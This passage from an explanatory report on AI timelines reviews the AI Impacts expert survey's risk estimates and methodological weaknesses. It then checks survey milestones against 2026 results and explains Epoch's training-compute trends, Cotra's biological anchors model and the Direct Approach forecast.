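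One of his reasons for merging is that people rarely quote both results. He looked at 20 publications that cited the preprint and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Merging makes it harder to quote only one result, but the merged date of 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that contradict each other. Even on FAOL alone, many respondents gave a probability near zero for 2080 and 2100 and many others gave one near 100%, so a date in the middle describes few people's views.

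### What the researchers said about risk

Every respondent divided 100% probability among five outcomes for the long-run impact of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Each then answered one of three questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The table gives the 2023 results.

| Outcome | What the question assumes | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
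|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad impact, such as extinction | HLMI will exist at some point | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | No stated assumption or deadline | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Failure to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | No stated assumption or deadline | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | Within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

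For the first question, the median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%. This is weak evidence that researchers had become less worried. On the two extinction questions that were also in the 2022 survey, the means barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2% and from 20.5% to 19.4%.

Wording affected these answers too. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was twice as high when the question named loss of control of AI as the cause as when it covered every way AI could bring about that outcome. This is inconsistent, because the broader question includes loss of control. AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random, so the most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

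The XPT's AI experts had a lower median, 3%, but they were forecasting extinction by 2100. The AI Impacts questions include disempowerment and mostly have no deadline. In October 2025, AI Impacts acknowledged in its *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other dangers. 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

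### Who answered, and who did not

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, posted a summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A reader replied that researchers who don't worry about AI might not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. With a 15% response rate, this could have skewed the results considerably. But according to AI Impacts, one analysis of earlier surveys suggests that about 10% is normal for mailings to more than 20,000 people.

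The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, though people could have found clues in its links to earlier surveys and the names of some of the authors. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

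Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. The team expected this to have little effect on the results. Women gave less extreme forecasts in both directions but made up only about a tenth of the researchers, and people in industry and academia had the same median forecast for extinction.

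Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. The headline figure therefore does not depend on people with a special interest in AI risk. But this comparison cannot account for any researchers who ignored the survey because they dismiss the subject.

About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. By a rough calculation, if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. A difference of nine percentage points between the two groups is plausible, though it would not necessarily lower the median by much.

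Respondents could claim $50 or have a similar sum donated to charity. AI Impacts offered payment because it should bring in people with no strong feelings about the topic, though it might also attract people who want to finish quickly. In a pilot, people who were promised the money responded at a substantially higher rate. Some answers were careless or confused. The researchers had to discard answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell for later years, which is impossible because the chance that an event has happened by a given year can't decrease as the years go on.

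AI Impacts also addresses the concern, suggested by the XPT team's experiment with odds and percentages, that people who write "5%" may mean something tiny. It argues that someone who believes the risk is one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%. This is a reasonable answer for the median, but it does not show that respondents could tell 5% from 2%.

### Expertise in AI and skill at forecasting

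The respondents are experts in building AI, which does not make them good at predicting it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the first two surveys with events up to 2023. By his admittedly subjective grading, the 352 respondents in 2016 did well. They were too early on six tasks and too late on six, and their median date for an AI that could write a good high-school history essay was exactly right.

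The 2022 respondents did much worse. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had managed by 2023, all earlier than the median forecast. The respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Some had happened before the survey. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median forecast for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT with achieving five other tasks a few months after the survey, though the median forecasts had put them four to ten years away.

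Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds about right for a hard problem, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the typical task moved three years later, halfway between not moving and moving the full six years that this habit would produce. If many respondents answer this way, the 2016 group may have been right partly by luck.

AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. It defends the survey by arguing that policy has to rely on somebody's guesses, and that the answers disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Unlike the second argument, using 2047 as a planning date requires the respondents to be good forecasters.

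### Four milestones checked in late 2026

The survey counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could have an AI doing it in less than a year if it chose to. A task that an AI first does in late 2026 may therefore have been feasible in 2025.

One of the nearer milestones was for AI to "download and finetune an existing open source LLM" from a one-sentence instruction, without further human help, and measurably improve its score on a benchmark. Fine-tuning a large language model (LLM) means training it a little further. The respondents gave this at least a 50% chance of happening by 2028. METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), found that public models can complete about half of a set of checkable tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. A simple fine-tuning job takes less time than that,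 so AI has very probably reached this milestone before 2028.

The forecasts for mathematics were much too late. Respondents gave a 50% chance by 2050 that an AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". In 2026 AI systems solved several problems of this kind:

- In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946, as The Decoder reported.
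- By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao explained it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).
- In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checked version, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).
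- In the same month OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science about how long certain logic problems take to solve.
- In November came a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

The milestone excludes proofs that AI produced with human help. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a good test because *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found the core algorithm with no human input. If that result counts as solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, the survey's date was at least 24 years too late.

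A related milestone was for AI to choose what to prove and "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" good enough for top journals. The survey's forecast for this was 2045. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), mention hundreds of AI-generated results that OpenAI released on 6 October, so "routinely" is now plausible. It is less clear whether AI has met the whole milestone, because the best-known proofs of 2026 settled questions that people had posed.

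The choice of average or median matters here too. Alexander gives a median of 2037 for the theorem task in the 2022 survey, eight years before the 2023 survey's date, yet Grace and colleagues found almost no change in the answers between the two years. Much of the eight-year difference probably comes from averaging the curves, and even 2037 now looks late.

The respondents also expected AI to write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list about 20 years before it reached either mathematics milestone. That gap was far too long, since it implies that AI could have written the novel around 2006. The respondents may have assumed that the tasks most people find hardest would also be hardest for machines. Proofs have the advantage that a computer can check them, while the quality of a novel is a matter of opinion.

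Progress on physical work has been slower. The survey gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine could "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home" from a one-sentence description and the information an electrician would get. In Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best general-purpose model controlled a simulated humanoid and succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. Wiring a real house is much harder, and the 2040 date may still prove about right.

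## Epoch's measurements of training compute

Epoch, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, mostly measures what developers have already done, whereas Metaculus, the XPT and the AI Impacts survey collect opinions. Epoch's best-known figures are for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes compute, data and algorithms as the three factors behind progress in machine learning, and studies compute because it is the easiest to measure. Models trained with more compute had generally been more capable, and training compute had grown at an unusually regular rate, so forecasters could extrapolate the trend. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that larger scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade.

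### How to estimate a model's compute

Some developers publish the figure. For the others, Epoch mainly uses two methods, which it explains in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. One is to count the operations. For each token of training text (a word or part of a word), a standard language model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in total:

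compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Meta's own figure.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the utilization, which is the share of top speed that the chips reach in practice. Utilization is typically 30–50% in large training runs, partly because chips have to wait for data.

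OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or hardware, so Epoch relied on secondhand reports. Its database table *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips, each capable of about 312 trillion operations per second. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a training time of 90 to 100 days. Training would have used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days at 30% utilization, or 3.4 × 10²⁵ over 100 days at 50%. Epoch's estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵, with a 90% range from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

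The two methods can give different estimates even when a developer publishes some details. For CodeFuse-13B, a coding model from the Chinese company Ant Group, the estimate based on chips is four times the estimate based on parameters and tokens, perhaps because the developers did not clearly state how many tokens they used.

When almost nothing else is known about a model, Epoch can estimate its training compute from its test scores. Epoch used this method to estimate 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, and has also used a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same model. Estimates made this way can't be used as evidence that compute predicts test scores, so Epoch advises researchers to leave them out of comparisons between the two.

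### How fast training compute has grown

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with improvements in chips. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled about every six months.

The largest models seemed to follow a slower trend. These models, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of their time, but their compute doubled only about every ten months. Over a decade, doubling every six months multiplies compute by about a million, and doubling every ten months by about 4,000. There were fewer than 20 of these models, so the slower growth could have been noise. Earlier analysts with even less data had found doubling times from 3.4 months to more than two years.

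In 2023 the researcher Andrew Lohn analysed Epoch's data and found that growth in training compute at the frontier had slowed after about 2017. Epoch AI re-examined this in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates, and partly agreed. Among models in the top ten by compute at release, growth had slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018. That figure excludes two later versions of AlphaGo, which used huge amounts of compute to play simulated games. Including them raises the starting point and cuts the later growth to 3.3 times a year.

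Epoch suggested, though not confidently, that researchers before 2018 had been running experiments far smaller than the available hardware allowed, so they could scale up quickly until they needed large, dedicated clusters of chips. Overall, it concluded that training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, so growth at the frontier had slowed to near the long-run trend but had not stalled.

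Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 gives a simple check on the growth rate. Epoch's database lists 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, from May 2020, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, from March 2023. That is a 67-fold increase, or 6.06 doublings, in 34 months. Compute therefore doubled every 5.6 months, growing by a factor of about 4.4 a year. The uncertainty about GPT-4 has a limited effect on this rate, which is 3.2 at the low end of Epoch's range and 5.7 at the high end.

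Someone extending the trend in mid-2020 would have been much less certain. Until then, training compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models overall and 6.9 a year for frontier models. Extending these rates from GPT-3 gives between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, a wide range that includes GPT-4.

### Spending, chips and algorithms

Epoch published almost 20 reports in 2023, and several help explain the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report*, the computation a dollar buys on AI chips had doubled every 2.1 years, or grown about 1.4 times a year. Epoch's Ben Cottier found that the cost of compute for a training run had grown about 3.1 times a year between 2009 and 2022. Multiplying the two rates gives 4.3, close to the growth in compute, so most of that growth came from companies spending more.

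Rising costs limit how far anyone can extrapolate the trend in training compute. If the cost of a training run was $50 million in 2022 and grew 3.1-fold each year, it would reach 1% of current world output by about 2031.

Better algorithms also let developers get the same performance from less compute. Forecasters often account for this with "effective compute", which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. In a December 2022 study, Epoch estimated the gain in image recognition at about 2.5 times a year. For language models, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2024) gives a gain equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months. Epoch also found in 2023 that some techniques for improving a finished model help as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute would, and usually cost less than a tenth of the original training.

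### From compute to a date: biological anchors

To turn these trends into a timeline, a forecaster also needs to know how much compute is enough. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to estimate this in 2020. Her "biological anchors" model forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It works in four steps:

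1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train TAI with the algorithms of 2020. The guesses come from biology, such as the computation that a human brain does in a lifetime or that all animals' brains did over the course of evolution. Together they form a very wide probability distribution.
2. Forecast the compute available for the largest training run each year, by multiplying spending by the computation that a dollar buys.
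3. Lower the requirement each year as algorithms improve.
4. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that the available compute would meet.

The model gave a 46% chance that enough compute would be available by 2050. Cotra's own median for TAI was 2050 until August 2022, when she moved it to 2040.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) put the XPT superforecasters' median forecasts of spending, chip prices and efficiency into Cotra's model. This lowered the model's probability of TAI by 2050 to 20% and moved its median date to about 2090. Another of the institute's posts gives the median as about 2080, but 2090 fits the model's results better. The model gives a 35% chance by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and a straight line between those points reaches 50% in 2088.

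| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

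Growth in spending makes the biggest difference, followed by the fall in prices. Between 2025 and 2050, Cotra's rates would multiply both spending and computation per dollar by about 1,000, if nothing capped the growth. The superforecasters' rates would multiply spending by 8 and computation per dollar by about 70. Cotra worked backwards from what a company might pay to build a transformative model. Many superforecasters started from current costs and added a modest increase, and some argued that costs had been stable at about $10 million for several years.

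Some of these inputs were already wrong when the institute published the comparison in July 2023. Chips were cheaper for their performance than both Cotra and the superforecasters had predicted, and the actual figure was outside the superforecasters' 90% range. Epoch estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022. The forecast of $35 million for 2024 was therefore too low before the tournament closed, as Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar noted in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (2023).

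Multiplying forecasts of spending by forecasts of FLOP per dollar gives an implied size for the largest training run, which can be compared with Epoch's later estimates. The superforecasters' figures imply about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, barely more than GPT-4. Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, is 19 times as high. But the XPT had asked for retail prices, and large companies pay a half to a third as much. Adjusting for this would reduce the error to a factor of between six and nine. Cotra's figures imply 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025, which is about eight times too high if Grok 4, the largest run Epoch lists, is the right comparison. Neither the superforecasters nor Cotra were clearly more accurate about the size of the largest run.

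The superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra only on algorithms, the input she got most wrong. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her assumptions with a later analysis by John Crox, who used Epoch's data. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3. She had relied mainly on a single study of image recognition, and warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year using Epoch's figures, compared with 3.6 using Cotra's. Crox put the new figures into a 2023 successor to her model and got a forecast of AGI in 2030.

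The superforecasters would probably not have agreed with the date of 2090, since their direct forecast for TAI by 2070 was far below the model's 35%. They also did not forecast how much compute TAI needs, which can matter more than all the other inputs. If the requirement is low enough, TAI could arrive very soon even at the slow growth rates they forecast.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch tried to replace the biological guesses with data from language models. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink with more parameters and data. As the errors shrink, a judge needs to read more of the model's writing to tell it from a person's. If even an expert could not tell them apart after reading something as long as a scientific paper, the model could presumably do the scientific work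 as well. The scaling law gives the compute needed to train such a model.

The result is meant as an upper bound, because other ways of automating people's work may take less compute than imitating them. It is also extremely uncertain, ranging from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ effective FLOP. One input is how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. Epoch took it from a poll of its own staff and called it perhaps the most subjective input in the model.

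In May 2023 Epoch added forecasts of spending, chips and algorithms, and released an interactive model. The model simulates many possible futures, in each of which TAI arrives when effective compute passes the requirement. The default settings gave a median of 2036. Using the XPT superforecasters' inputs moved the median to 2065, and using the tournament experts' inputs moved it to 2052, mainly because both groups expected spending to grow much more slowly. Epoch had extended past trends to get spending growth of 34–91% a year, while the superforecasters' range was 6–11%.

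These dates are sensitive to the model's inputs. Epoch revised the model several times up to January 2024, partly by raising the assumed growth in spending to 146–246% a year. It now gives a default median of 2029, with a one-in-ten chance that TAI arrives after 2084 or not at all. Epoch says the results are not its researchers' overall views. The model can produce an early date despite the wide range of possible compute requirements because effective compute grows so fast. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 2.5-fold, effective compute grows tenfold a year and would cross all 14 orders of magnitude in 14 years. A high requirement would delay TAI by decades only because spending cannot keep growing at that rate.

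### Growth and limits in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI places above that threshold.

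Training compute has become a less complete guide to what models can do. Epoch AI's figures cover only the final training run, so they leave out both the experiments before it and the compute a model uses to answer questions. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, though its development as a whole probably used more. The compute used to answer questions grew in importance after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecast based only on the trend in training compute would have missed that change. Since that release, the best score on Epoch's combined index of AI abilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason in this way.

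Growth in training compute may also be hard to sustain. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023. Developers have made up some of the difference by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown 1.4 times a year, but expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Together, these two rates account for growth of only 3.5 times a year, so developers must also have been putting a growing share of their chips into their largest runs, which they cannot do indefinitely.

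The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is slower than training compute has grown. Developers can get around the limits of a single site by spreading a training run over several. Epoch estimated in 2024 that language models would use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032, but it still expects the main trends to continue through 2030.
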